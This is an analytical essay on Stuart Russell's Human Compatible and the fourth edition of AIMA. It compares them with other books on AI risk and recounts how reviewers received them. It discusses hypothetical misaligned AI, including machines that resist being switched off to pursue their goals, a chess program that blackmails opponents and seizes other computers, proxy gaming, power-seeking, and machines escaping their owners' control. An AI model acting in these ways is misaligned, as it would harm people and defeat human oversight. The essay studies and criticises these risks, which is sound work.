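In the first chapter, Russell imagines an email exchange in which a superior alien civilization warns humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and an automatic reply says that humanity is out of the office. He thinks people have responded to the prospect of superintelligent AI in much the same way, though he adds that they have some say over AI, which they wouldn't have over aliens. The comparison is also loose because aliens would have their own purposes, while his argument is about machines that have only the purposes people give them. The emails may convince a reader that the arrival of superintelligent AI would be momentous, but they give no reason to expect that it would be bad.

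Russell thought it "quite unlikely" that superhuman AI would arrive within a few years, but he warned against relying on that. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine." Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent scientist's dismissal can fail overnight, but not how often this happens.

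Chapter 5 introduces the gorilla problem, which is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. About ten million years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now survive only if humans let them. Stopping AI research would be one way to avoid the gorillas' position, but Russell expects that to fail because human-level AI would be worth thousands of trillions of dollars. Much of the research also consists of mathematical ideas on whiteboards, so nobody knows in advance which ideas to ban. He concludes that people first have to understand why better AI might be bad, and his answer is the King Midas problem.

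These are different problems. Gorillas are at the mercy of humans because humans are more capable, and gorillas never had a chance to choose what humans would want. AI designers have a chance to choose a machine's objectives, and Russell's hopes depend on it. But even a machine whose objectives exactly matched people's would be more powerful than they are, and people would have to trust that its objectives would not change.

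To show what a wrong objective could do, Russell picks goals that readers will admire. A machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumors to everyone alive, because that is the quickest way to test millions of compounds. Another, told to reverse ocean acidification, finds a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Readers can't dismiss curing cancer as too silly a goal to give a powerful machine, as they can with Bostrom's paper clips.

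A milder example shows why each added rule helps only a little. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible drives at 180 miles per hour. If its passenger adds that it must obey the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic to stay at the limit. With enough added rules, it will drive roughly like a skilled person in a hurry. Russell thinks adding rules this way can work for cars, because engineers can test them in simulators and with professional drivers ready to take over. He doubts it can work for a system that affects the whole world, because nobody can test such a system in advance or start over.

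### Replies to the skeptics

Some of the objections in Chapter 6 of *Human Compatible* are easy to rebut. One well-known AI researcher argued that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Russell doesn't name the people who made such remarks, because he thinks they might want to retract them.

Russell names Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees survive only because people let them. A machine wouldn't need to beat people at everything to gain control over them.

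Andrew Ng, who had worked with Russell on inverse reinforcement learning, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In his article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, based on this chapter, Russell answers that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparations will take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to work on it. He also thinks Ng's comparison is misleading because people aren't trying to fill Mars, but they are spending heavily on more capable AI. He thinks a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe.

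The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to remove any serious risk from AI. Russell points out that such a culture consists of people who, like him, look for possible failures and warn about them.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be smart enough to subvert society in pursuit of its goals without understanding that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that the machine might understand this and carry on anyway. This reply is weaker if engineers can train a machine to do what people mean, since people's intentions would then be part of its objective.

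Russell suspects that tribalism explains much of the denial, with researchers defending AI against what they see as an attack. He ends the article by complaining that the skeptics "have not even tried" to explain why nobody will ever develop superintelligent AI. This is unfair to some of them. In the book he discusses philosophers who claim it is impossible, and his notes cite attempts by Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose and John Searle to argue this.

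### What the book kept from the forums

Readers of LessWrong would have recognized much of Chapters 5 and 6. Russell keeps Omohundro's claim that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. He also keeps Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he illustrates by saying that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to visit addresses divisible by 17.

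Russell is more cautious about the intelligence explosion. Each improvement a machine makes to itself might lead to a smaller one. In his example, a gain of 16 percent makes possible a gain of 8 percent, then 4, then 2, and the process stops at about 36 percent above the starting level. He thinks an explosion is possible and would leave no time to solve the problem of control, but his argument about objectives doesn't depend on one.

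Chapter 5 of *Human Compatible* differs from earlier discussions on a forum more in vocabulary than in ideas. Russell writes about "value alignment" and "instrumental goals," and doesn't use "Friendly AI" or "corrigibility." Readers therefore don't have to learn the forum's jargon, but they also can't easily tell that its members had discussed these ideas at length.

In the endnotes, Russell credits Omohundro with the notion of instrumental goals. He refers readers to a 2013 MIRI report by Yudkowsky for a discussion of diminishing returns. To illustrate the effect of Good's prediction, he quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, who said it hit him "like a train." He also writes that "coherent extrapolated volition," Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a machine should work out what humanity would want on reflection, broadly resembles Russell's own first principle. In the text of Chapter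 6, Russell quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who recalled that in 2007 most people thought only "random Internet crackpots" took AI risk seriously.

In his notes, Russell credits Yudkowsky with less on badly chosen objectives. The notes to Chapter 5 cite Wiener's books on the King Midas problem, but none of Yudkowsky's posts on wishes and fragile values. The notes therefore don't show where Russell first encountered the claim that objectives leave things out.

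### Feeds that change their users

Scott Alexander noted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) that Russell builds his case from present-day systems and turns to the far future only when he has to. The most important of these systems is the social media feed, which Russell describes in his first chapter as "an inkling of the fire we're playing with." Companies typically design feeds to maximize the chance that users click on what they are shown. Russell argues that such a feed learns to change people to make them easier to predict, rather than learning what they like, and that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. He lists the results as the resurgence of fascism, the breakdown of the social contract behind democracy, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

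An example with invented numbers shows when a feed would gain from changing a reader's views. Suppose a moderate reader clicks on half of the articles she sees, but would click on 90 percent if she held strong views and saw only articles that agreed with them. Changing her views takes 20 articles, and she clicks on 30 percent of those. Over 1,000 articles, the feed gets 500 clicks if it leaves her views alone. If it changes them, it gets 6 clicks from the first 20 articles and 882 from the other 980, for a total of 888.

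An algorithm that maximizes only the chance of the next click would never start pushing readers toward extremes, because a 30 percent chance is worse than a 50 percent chance. Russell grants in an endnote that a simple supervised learning algorithm may not have this effect unless a company uses it with A/B testing. In an A/B test, the company gives two versions of a feed to different users and keeps the version that does better. Suppose one version happens to push readers toward extremes. After 20 articles it is behind by 6 clicks to 10, but after 30 the two are level, and after 1,000 it is far ahead. A long enough test would therefore select it, even if no part of the system planned the effect. The endnote also says that reinforcement learning and bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options and counting clicks, "will have this effect" if they keep track of the user's state. That claim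 is too strong for an algorithm that credits each choice with only the click right after it.

The calculation explains why a feed might make people predictable, but not why it would make them extreme. Someone who reads only about cricket can be very predictable without having extreme views. Russell's claim about extreme views is an extra assumption, and neither the chapter nor its endnote cites a study to support it. LeCun also says that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years before the book appeared.

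Later research gives the mechanism some theoretical support. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Russell and two co-authors trained recommenders by reinforcement learning on simulated users. The recommenders learned to shift the users' preferences, but this result depends on how the researchers programmed those preferences to change.

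Studies of real platforms have found much smaller effects than Russell describes. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) examined the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans and found no evidence that YouTube's recommendations were systematically driving people to far-right videos. People who watched those videos tended to seek similar material elsewhere on the web. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly. That result can't rule out slower effects, or effects on a whole society, since everyone else kept the ranked feed. Critics later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking to reduce misinformation during the study.

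Two other studies suggest that ranking does matter. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered people's X feeds for ten days to show more or less material hostile to the other party, which shifted their feelings about that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter and found that its engagement-based ranking promoted angry and hostile political posts. Users did not prefer these posts to the ones in a chronological feed. None of these four studies measured whether a feed made its users more predictable.

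Russell's argument against fixed objectives doesn't depend on the social media example. The four premises apply to the care home and the coffee robot whether or not any feed has changed anyone's politics. But without the example, he loses his main evidence that a wrong objective has already done damage on a global scale, and readers who find machines that give people cancer far-fetched may have relied on that evidence. The Twitter audit would have been a better example because he could use it without having to explain the rise of fascism. It concerns a real system that maximized a measurable quantity and neglected something its users cared about, which is his point about omitted variables.

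### Talks, an op-ed and a reissue

People who had seen Russell's TED talk already knew most of the book's images. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) showed gorillas meeting to discuss whether producing humans had been a good idea, and asked his audience to remember that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." One copy of the transcript lists about 1.5 million views. He also used jokes to explain some of the difficulties with his own proposal. In one, a household robot with nothing in the fridge cooks the family's cat because it hasn't learned that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. In another, a robot leaves its hungry owner without dinner because people in South Sudan need help more urgently.

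After the talk, the host, Chris Anderson, asked whether designers could build in a rule that the machine must always let a human switch it off. Russell called that "a terrible idea" and gave the example of a self-driving car carrying a five-year-old.

Russell published an op-ed in the *New York Times* in October 2019, the same month as the book, and Melanie Mitchell answered it in the same newspaper a few weeks later. Russell's op-ed claimed that machines uncertain about people's objectives "will always defer to humans," however intelligent they become. His own example of the five-year-old contradicts this, as do the off-switch games. He was more careful about the schedule. He thought the new model could take a decade to work out and had to be ready before machines surpassed people in the areas that matter.

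The AI researcher Rohin Shah summarized *Human Compatible* and some of the papers that had influenced it in his Alignment Newsletter, and reposted the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Russell reached a much larger audience in 2021, when he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks. His four lectures, "Living with Artificial Intelligence," covered weapons and jobs as well as the problem of control.

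The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023) announced a British reissue on September 28, 2023. The reissue adds an afterword of about 25 pages on developments since 2019, a period in which large language models reached the public. Russell left the argument in the opening chapter unchanged, including his remark that success was quite unlikely in the next few years. His tone had already changed in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that July, in which Russell (2023) said that many researchers felt artificial general intelligence was on the horizon, and that nobody knew the internal principles on which large language models operate.

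### Four other accounts of the danger

Other popular books locate the problem in different places.

| Book | What goes wrong | Illustration | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | One machine gains overwhelming power while pursuing a goal that omits what people value | Told to make people smile, it paralyzes their faces into smiles | Solve the control problem before anyone builds such a machine |
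| Max Tegmark, *Life 3.0* (2017) | A machine's goals differ from people's, or a few people use it to rule the rest | A company secretly uses its AI to take over the world | Do safety research and discuss widely which future people want |
| Stuart Russell, *Human Compatible* (2019) | People give a capable machine a fixed objective that is incomplete | A machine gives everyone tumors to speed up cancer research | Build machines that are uncertain about what people want |
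| Brian Christian, *The Alignment Problem* (2020) | Systems learn the wrong lesson from their data or rewards | A medical model rates pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk | Make systems fairer, easier to inspect and better at learning what people value |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Training gives a machine goals that nobody chose | Evolution selected people for having children, and they invented contraception | Stop the development of superintelligence worldwide |

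Bostrom and Russell largely agree on how a badly chosen goal leads to disaster, but Bostrom spends far more of his book on power, asking how quickly a machine could pull ahead of everyone else and whether it could then prevent rivals from appearing. Russell can leave those questions aside because he blames the way AI researchers define success, which doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses.

Russell cites the opening story of *Life 3.0* as a case of a superintelligent machine gradually taking over the world without anyone noticing. In Tegmark's story, a team of people owns the machine and directs it throughout. The machine does what its owners want, so their objective isn't wrong from their point of view, and Russell's replacement for the standard model would not obviously stop them. Later in the book, Tegmark considers whether the machine could escape its owners' control.

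Christian, a science writer, stays closest to systems that people have built. In his medical example, researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the data because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The model met its objective of predicting deaths, but doctors needed to know who would die without treatment. This is a modest version of Russell's problem that doesn't require a superintelligent machine.

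Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers don't put a purpose into a modern AI system at all, whether right or wrong. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well in training, and whatever goals it ends up with are a by-product. Wiener told people to be sure of the purpose they put into the machine, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a perfect description of what people want would not be enough, because nobody knows how to reliably make a machine adopt it.

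The second chapter of *Human Compatible* already contained most of the material for this argument. Russell explains that evolution gave animals a reward system as a rough guide to behavior that spreads their genes, and that this system can mislead them. The pygmy three-toed sloth, for example, appears to be addicted to a Valium-like substance in the leaves it eats and may be going extinct. Russell uses the sloth to show that a reward can differ from what it is supposed to promote. Yudkowsky and Soares use similar examples to show that a process that selects for one thing can produce a creature that wants another.

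If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, Russell's replacement for the standard model has the same weakness, because engineers would still have to train a machine that really aims to satisfy human preferences. The comparison with evolution may exaggerate the difficulty, since engineers can test a system and correct it during training, whereas evolution had no foresight. The disagreement leads to opposite advice. Because Russell expected any attempt to stop AI research to fail, he set out to redesign the machines. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to find a safe design in time, so they want governments to agree to stop.

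## What the fourth edition of the textbook changed

Russell's plan to redesign AI depends on AI developers, many of whom learn the subject from AIMA. The fourth edition appeared in April 2020, six months after *Human Compatible*, and its first few pages contain the argument against fixed objectives. Most of the algorithms in the rest of the textbook still work toward a fixed objective.

### A new definition in the preface

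In the preface to the third edition, Russell and Norvig defined AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from their environment and perform actions. Their list of new material covered search, planning, logic, machine learning and web search, but not objectives. It included the belief state, the set of situations an agent might be in given what it has observed, which they used in the chapters on search and planning. With a belief state, an agent could be uncertain about its situation, but the edition assumed that it knew its objective.

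In the fourth edition's preface, Russell and Norvig explain that they used to define the goal of AI as creating systems that try to maximize expected utility, with the designers supplying the utility. They write that "we no longer assume that the objective is fixed and known." The system may be uncertain about what the people it works for really want, and if so, it must learn what to maximize and act appropriately in the meantime. This change is fifth in their list, after several about machine learning, language, vision and robots.

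Under the new definition, a system only "may" be uncertain about the objective, so a chess program with a fixed objective still counts as AI, as the special case in which the uncertainty is zero. Russell and Norvig go further in the first chapter, where they argue that if people can't transfer their objectives to a machine perfectly, the machine should pursue those objectives while being "necessarily uncertain as to what they are." An engineer who believes she has written down a complete objective for her route planner can accept the preface and still think the first chapter's advice doesn't apply to her.

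### The car in the garage and the cheating chess program

The first chapter describes AI as the construction of agents that do the right thing, as defined by the objective people give them. Russell and Norvig call this the standard model and immediately make two corrections to it. The first is that real agents have to settle for less than perfect rationality, which takes too much computation. The second, in section 1.1.5, "Beneficial machines," is that the standard model is "probably not the right model in the long run" because it assumes a fully specified objective.

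The fourth edition's main example is a self-driving car, whose obvious objective is to reach the destination safely. Every road carries some risk from other drivers and faulty equipment, so a car with a strict goal of safety would never leave the garage. The designers have to decide how much risk a trip is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake to avoid shaking its passenger.

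An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on such a decision. Suppose arriving on time is worth 1, arriving late 0.9, and staying in the garage 0. The fast route has a one-in-a-million risk of injury, and the slow route has half that risk. If an injury counts as a loss of *w*, the fast route is worth 1 − *w*/1,000,000 and the slow one 0.9 − *w*/2,000,000. The car takes the fast route if *w* is below 200,000, takes the slow one if *w* is between 200,000 and 1.8 million, and stays in the garage if *w* is higher. Someone has to choose *w* before the car drives anywhere, and most people would struggle to give their own figure to within a factor of ten.

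Russell and Norvig first use chess as an example of a task that comes with its objective built in, so the standard model applies. Later in the section, they consider a chess machine that can reason and act beyond the chessboard. It might hypnotize or blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent is thinking, or take over other computers to get more processing power. They write that this behavior would not be insane or unintelligent, because it follows logically from making winning the machine's only objective.

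The two cases have the same objective and differ only in the available actions. This is why Russell accepts the standard model only where the objective covers everything the machine can affect.

Two claims in the section are stronger than the evidence for them. Russell and Norvig write that nobody can anticipate all the ways a machine with a fixed objective might misbehave. This is plausible for a machine that acts in the wider world, but their only support for it is the examples. They also write that a more intelligent system with an incorrect objective will have more negative consequences. But as the scheduler in the care home became more intelligent, it could improve matters before it made them worse. An introduction for undergraduates has to simplify, but they could have added "beyond some point" to this claim.

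### Whose opinion it is

Zack M. Davis, who posted extracts from the textbook on LessWrong in 2020, noticed that the third edition discussed the danger as part of a survey of scholars' views, while in the fourth Russell and Norvig make the case themselves in the introduction. The section on risks was on page 1034 of the third edition, but the fourth raises the matter within five pages of the start of Chapter 1.

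Davis is mostly right, but he slightly overstates the contrast between the editions. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig had already written in their own voice that a static utility function was inadequate, and the fourth still surveys other people's opinions in section 1.5, "Risks and Benefits of AI." But in the fourth edition, the survey leads to a position that Russell and Norvig defend.

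Section 1.5 retells the gorilla problem from *Human Compatible* but moves the split between gorillas and humans from ten million years ago to about seven million. Russell and Norvig accept that unease about superintelligent machines is natural. They write that if such a machine were a black box from outer space, it would be wise to be careful about opening it. But people design AI systems, they argue, so if machines took control, the cause would be a design failure, and people can look for its source. Yudkowsky and Soares later rejected this step because they think engineers who train a modern system don't design its goals.

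Russell and Norvig cite Wiener to explain the source of the failure. They add that he began thinking about AI's long-term future after seeing Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to beat Samuel. They then tell the story of King Midas and conclude that the answer to Wiener's problem is to put no definite purpose into the machine.

Russell and Norvig give other people less credit. They cite Yudkowsky and Omohundro together in one parenthesis, as authors who raised the concern that creating superintelligence might be a bad idea. They credit Turing with the same concern in his 1951 lecture, and Samuel Butler with an earlier version in 1863. They cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside public statements by Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Martin Rees and Elon Musk as a sign that the worry has spread, not as the source of any particular argument.

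In 2009, by contrast, Russell and Norvig had linked Yudkowsky and Omohundro to specific ideas, crediting Omohundro with the point that even an innocuous chess program could be dangerous. "Beneficial machines" also describes a dangerous chess program but doesn't mention him. By adopting the argument, Russell and Norvig gave it far more authority than a survey could, but they also made its history harder to see. Someone who read only these two sections would conclude that Wiener had found the problem in 1960, and would not learn who had worked on it before Bostrom.

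In the third edition's acknowledgments, Russell and Norvig also thank Omohundro and Yudkowsky, among many others, for especially helpful comments. Russell, Norvig, or both had therefore received comments from the two men by 2009, as well as reading their work. The list doesn't show who received the comments or whether they were about risk.

### Where the new material sits

Russell and Norvig reorganized the book considerably for the fourth edition. Comparing its contents pages with those of the third edition shows what they added and moved.

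| Part of the book | Third edition | Fourth edition |
|---|---|---|
| First chapter | No section on risks | "Beneficial machines" and "Risks and Benefits of AI" |
| Simple decisions | Last topic is expert systems | Last topic is "Unknown Preferences" |
| Game theory | Two sections in a chapter on complex decisions | A separate chapter, which includes assistance games |
| Reinforcement learning | No section on inferring rewards | A section on apprenticeship and inverse reinforcement learning |
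| Robotics | No section on people | "Humans and Robots" |
| Ethics | 6 pages, including risks | 19 pages |
| Final chapter | Ends with "What If AI Does Succeed?" | Ends with "AI Architectures" |

The contents list from the French bookseller Eyrolles confirms that "Unknown Preferences" is section 16.7 in the American edition. In the third edition, section 16.7 was "Decision-Theoretic Expert Systems." The book had ended with the question of what happens if AI succeeds since 1995, and the authors now address it at the beginning.

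At the end of section 1.5, Russell and Norvig list the chapters that cover the new framework. Chapter 16 contains the off-switch result, Chapter 18 defines assistance games, and Chapter 22 covers inverse reinforcement learning. Chapter 27 discusses two difficulties. The mental process that turns people's preferences into choices is complex and hard to reverse, and people may not have consistent preferences, individually or as a group. The Global Edition, sold outside North America, has an extra chapter and a slightly different order, so this material is in Chapters 15, 17, 23 and 28.

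The page numbers of the Global Edition give a rough estimate of how much of the book covers this material. The figures for assistance games and for the safety part of the ethics section are guesses, because the contents list doesn't give separate page numbers for them.

| Material | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| "Beneficial machines" and "Risks and Benefits of AI" | 4 |
| "Unknown Preferences" | 4 |
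| Assistance games (a guess) | 3 |
| Apprenticeship and inverse reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Safety and the difficulties with preferences (a guess) | 4 |
| **Narrow total** | **18** |
| "Humans and Robots" | 7 |
| The rest of the ethics section | 15 |
| **Broad total** | **40** |

The main text has 1,055 pages, so the narrow count comes to about 1.7 percent of it and the broad count to about 3.8 percent. Even the narrow count is generous in including inverse reinforcement learning, since a machine can use it and still follow the standard model. Doubling both guesses would raise the narrow share to only 2.4 percent. For comparison, the two chapters on deep learning take up 64 pages.

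Russell and Norvig estimate that about 25 percent of the fourth edition is brand new, compared with about 20 percent of the third. That amounts to about 264 of the fourth edition's 1,055 pages. Even if every page on the new framework and related topics were new, those pages would make up only about 15 percent of the new material. Most of the rest reflects changes in the technology.

Nine contributing writers helped with the fourth edition, including Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who had co-written the papers on assistance games and the off-switch game. Pearson's page for Russell and Norvig links other contributors to specific topics: Michael Wooldridge to the chapter on multiagent decisions, Ian Goodfellow to deep learning, and Judea Pearl to causality. It doesn't mention Dragan. Given her field, she most likely worked on the robotics chapter, especially its section on humans and robots,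 but neither that page nor the title page confirms this. It is also unclear who drafted the pages on assistance games in Wooldridge's chapter.

### The chapters that kept the standard model

Russell and Norvig acknowledge that little of the book follows their new definition. They call it "perhaps unfortunate" that researchers have done almost all their work within the standard model, and admit that almost all of the edition's technical material therefore reflects it. In the Global Edition, nearly 500 pages separate the end of section 1.5 from "Unknown Preferences." The pages in between cover search, game playing, logic, planning and probability. Most problems in the search and planning chapters come with goals or costs already specified.

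Part of the explanation is that a textbook can teach only what researchers have worked out. In an essay for OpenMind, a website run by the Spanish bank BBVA, Russell wrote that AI studies how to achieve objectives, not how to design them. He added that the other fields built on optimization also offer little help in identifying what people really want. By 2020 the new framework had produced some early results, but it had far less research behind it than search algorithms, which had been studied for sixty years.

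At present, a search program receives a single cost function, as Russell describes in *If We Succeed*. A search chapter rewritten to fit the new definition would roughly need to give the program a set of possible cost functions and a probability for each.

For example, a driver can take a highway, which takes 40 minutes and costs $8 in tolls, or a free back road, which takes 55 minutes. The planner is uncertain whether the driver values her time at $1 or 20 cents a minute, and assigns equal probability to each.

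| Value of a minute | Highway | Back road |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $48 | $55 |
| $0.20 | $16 | $11 |
| Average | $32 | $33 |

As with the two medical treatments, a planner that can't learn any more can run the old algorithm on the average costs, which picks the highway. Not much else in the chapter would have to change. For example, A* search uses a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost, and is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost route if the heuristic never overestimates. If each possible cost function has such a heuristic, the average of the heuristics never overestimates the average cost, so A* is still guaranteed to find the route with the lowest average cost.

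The chapter would have to change if the driver could answer questions. Asking first lowers the average cost to (48 + 11)/2 = $29.50, and the solution changes from a list of roads to a branching plan to ask the driver, then choose a road based on the answer.

AIMA already teaches students how to find branching plans. Chapter 4 covers search when the agent can't observe everything about its situation, using the belief states that Russell and Norvig brought forward in the third edition. A rewritten chapter could treat the driver's preferences as one more thing the agent can't observe directly. Russell and Norvig made a similar change when they stopped assuming that a searching agent always knows where it is.

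But preferences are harder to handle than positions. A robot lost in a building usually has a map of the places it could be, while nobody has a complete list of what drivers might care about. If every cost function the planner considers counts only minutes and dollars, no answer from the driver can lead it to avoid the village on the back road. The chapter would also need a model of how people answer, since a driver in a hurry may say "whichever" when she does have a preference. Finally, it would need a way to keep the computation manageable, because a planner that considers every possible question and answer has far more branches to search than one that considers only roads.

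Planning would need a further change. In classical planning, the goal is a list of conditions that must be true at the end, and the planner ignores everything else. If the goal is that a parcel is in the kitchen, a plan that breaks a vase on the way is as good as one that doesn't, unless breaking it takes more steps. Adding "and the vase is intact" protects only the vase. A planner that is uncertain about preferences would have to allow for people caring about unlisted conditions, and find out whether they do before changing them. How to do that without asking about every object in the house is a research question that revising a textbook chapter can't settle.

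Students would also still need the old algorithms. AssistanceZero, the program that helped people build houses in Minecraft, isn't told which house they want, but it uses the same kind of search as programs that play Go. Learning to search with a known objective is a reasonable first step toward searching with an unknown one, though the fourth edition leaves students to learn most of the latter on their own.

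### What other textbooks did

Other authors have discussed the danger of wrong objectives without changing how they define their subject. The second edition of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard introduction to that field, states early on that goals can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal, which is the standard model. The final chapter discusses how hard it is to design a reward that produces the behavior people want. It mentions inverse reinforcement learning as one approach and cites both Wiener and Bostrom on getting what you ask for instead of what you intend. Sutton and Barto treat this as a serious engineering problem for people who use rewards, and don't suggest that the field should give up its framework.

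For the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, which covers much the same ground as AIMA, Poole and Mackworth (2023) added a chapter on the social impact of AI and a section on the subject to every other chapter. AIMA's fourth edition has no comparable headings in its search and planning chapters. But social impact is a much broader topic than fixed objectives, and includes beneficial uses as well as harms. Poole and Mackworth want students to imagine an agent that has "complex preferences," among other abilities, and acts in a world it can only partly observe. In the preface, they don't discuss how it would handle uncertainty about someone else's preferences.

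Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) covers the topic only in its closing chapter on ethics, written with the philosopher Travis LaCroix. The chapter begins with value alignment and explains that this is difficult because people struggle to define their values, encode them as an objective, and make sure that a trained model pursues that objective. Russell's critique is mainly about the first two problems. The third is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and it follows naturally from the book's previous twenty chapters on training neural networks.

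The fullest treatment is in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), a book on AI safety rather than a general AI textbook. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, wrote it for readers with no background in AI or philosophy. He sorts catastrophic risks into four groups: malicious use, races between companies or countries, accidents caused by badly run organizations, and rogue AI systems. Russell's concern belongs mostly to the last group, so the book presents it as one danger among several instead of as a flaw in how the field defines AI.

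Even so, Hendrycks gives parts of the argument more space than Russell and Norvig do. He spends about seven pages on proxy gaming, ten on power-seeking, and nine on preferences. Proxy gaming is his name for a system exploiting the gap between a measurable objective and the real one. In discussing preferences, he separates what people choose, what they say they want, and what they would want if they were better informed. These distinctions matter for any machine that has to learn preferences from behavior. He also covers goals that emerge or drift without anyone specifying them, which the argument against fixed objectives doesn't address.

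AIMA is the only one of these books that changed its definition of AI because of the problem. Russell and Norvig were unusually well placed to do this, since one of them had spent years arguing for the new definition. The other authors had no such stake in it and could describe wrong objectives as a difficulty within the existing framework.

### No sign of a fifth edition

In July 2026 Pearson still listed the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig as the current one. There is no public sign of a fifth edition, which would be the obvious place for rewritten chapters on search and planning. Pearson's later dates are for versions of the fourth edition. The original is dated April 2020, another listing gives December 2021 and a 2022 copyright, and one Global Edition is dated July 2024.

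Some web pages date the fourth edition to 2026 and describe a book that doesn't exist. The Pulse Gazette's *Stuart Russell's 2026 AI Update Rewrites the Rulebook* names Emma Brunskill, a Stanford computer scientist, as Russell's new co-author and reports 147 pages on safety in Chapters 22 to 24. The real title page names Norvig as co-author and doesn't list Brunskill, even among the contributors. Chapters 22 to 24 of the American edition cover reinforcement learning and language. The real edition also still has a 13-page section on heuristic search, although the article claims it dropped detailed coverage of A* search.

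## How reviewers received the two books

David Leslie's review of *Human Compatible* appeared in *Nature* on October 2, 2019, six days before the book went on sale. Most of the other reviewers also published before the fourth edition of AIMA came out in April 2020, so they judged Russell's argument in its popular form. Newspaper critics largely accepted it. Academics were more likely to dispute his account of intelligence or complain that he paid too much attention to superintelligence. Readers who already knew the argument from forums mostly agreed about the danger but doubted the remedy.

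### Newspapers and magazines

In the *Guardian*, Ian Sample called the book "convincing" and the most important one on AI that year. Richard Waters of the *Financial Times* praised its "bracing intellectual rigour," and Matthew Hutson of the *Wall Street Journal* found it exciting and full of dry wit. James McConnachie of the London *Times* thought the technical parts were too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy, but he still called the book "fascinating and significant."

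The praise on the jacket is weaker evidence, because publishers pick favorable lines. The Center for Human-Compatible AI quotes two such endorsements in its announcement of the 2023 reissue. Max Tegmark called the book "a must-read," and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called it the most important book he had read in quite some time. Tegmark had also co-written an article with Russell on the same danger in 2014.

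John Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, wrote in *Times Higher Education* that Russell had found a "well-argued middle ground." Gilbey thought it would be unwise to forgo uses such as medical diagnosis, but wanted society to think much harder about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He ended with the risk that people lose their autonomy to an AI they can no longer manage, and reported that the solution was likely to be cultural rather than technical.

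This conflates two of Russell's concerns. One, as Rohin Shah explains in his summary of the book, is that people could lose their autonomy by delegating everything to machines that do exactly what their owners want. Education might help with that. The other is machines with the wrong objective, for which Russell proposes a technical remedy.

Mark Vernon, in *AI and forgetting being human*, a review for the *Church Times*, was more afraid of this dependence than of machines that outwit people. He also doubted that anyone with the resources to build such machines would leave the machines' goals open, since such people tend to have clearly specified goals of their own. Russell expects the market to push the other way. Shah, for example, says he would pay a lot for an assistant that learns when he likes to have meetings and schedules them without asking. But his example shows only that people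 will pay for a machine that learns their preferences, and they may not pay extra for one that stays uncertain about them.

### Leslie and the meaning of intelligence

Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, began by praising the book. In the extracts reproduced by Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, he called it "a major stride in AI studies" and said that Russell "incisively discusses the misuses of AI." But he was surprised that Russell said so little about the benefits AI was already bringing, such as better detection of disease and help with disaster relief.

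Leslie's main complaint was that Russell defines "intelligence" far too narrowly, reducing it to instrumental rationality, or skill at achieving objectives, whatever they are. He also thought that Russell came close to admitting this, which made Russell's account "dizzyingly inconsistent."

Leslie probably had in mind the passages where Russell discusses what AI still lacks. According to Shah, these include common sense, the ability to build on earlier learning, and a way of deciding what to think about next. But a machine's need for these abilities doesn't contradict the definition of intelligence. Someone can define a good sprinter as a person who runs 100 meters quickly and also say that sprinters need strong legs and a fast start. Similarly, a machine may need common sense to achieve its objectives in the real world, even if the definition doesn't include it.

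Leslie then criticized Russell's examples of AI disasters, such as the robot that cooks the family cat and the machine that gives everyone tumors, writing that "one struggles to identify any intelligence here."

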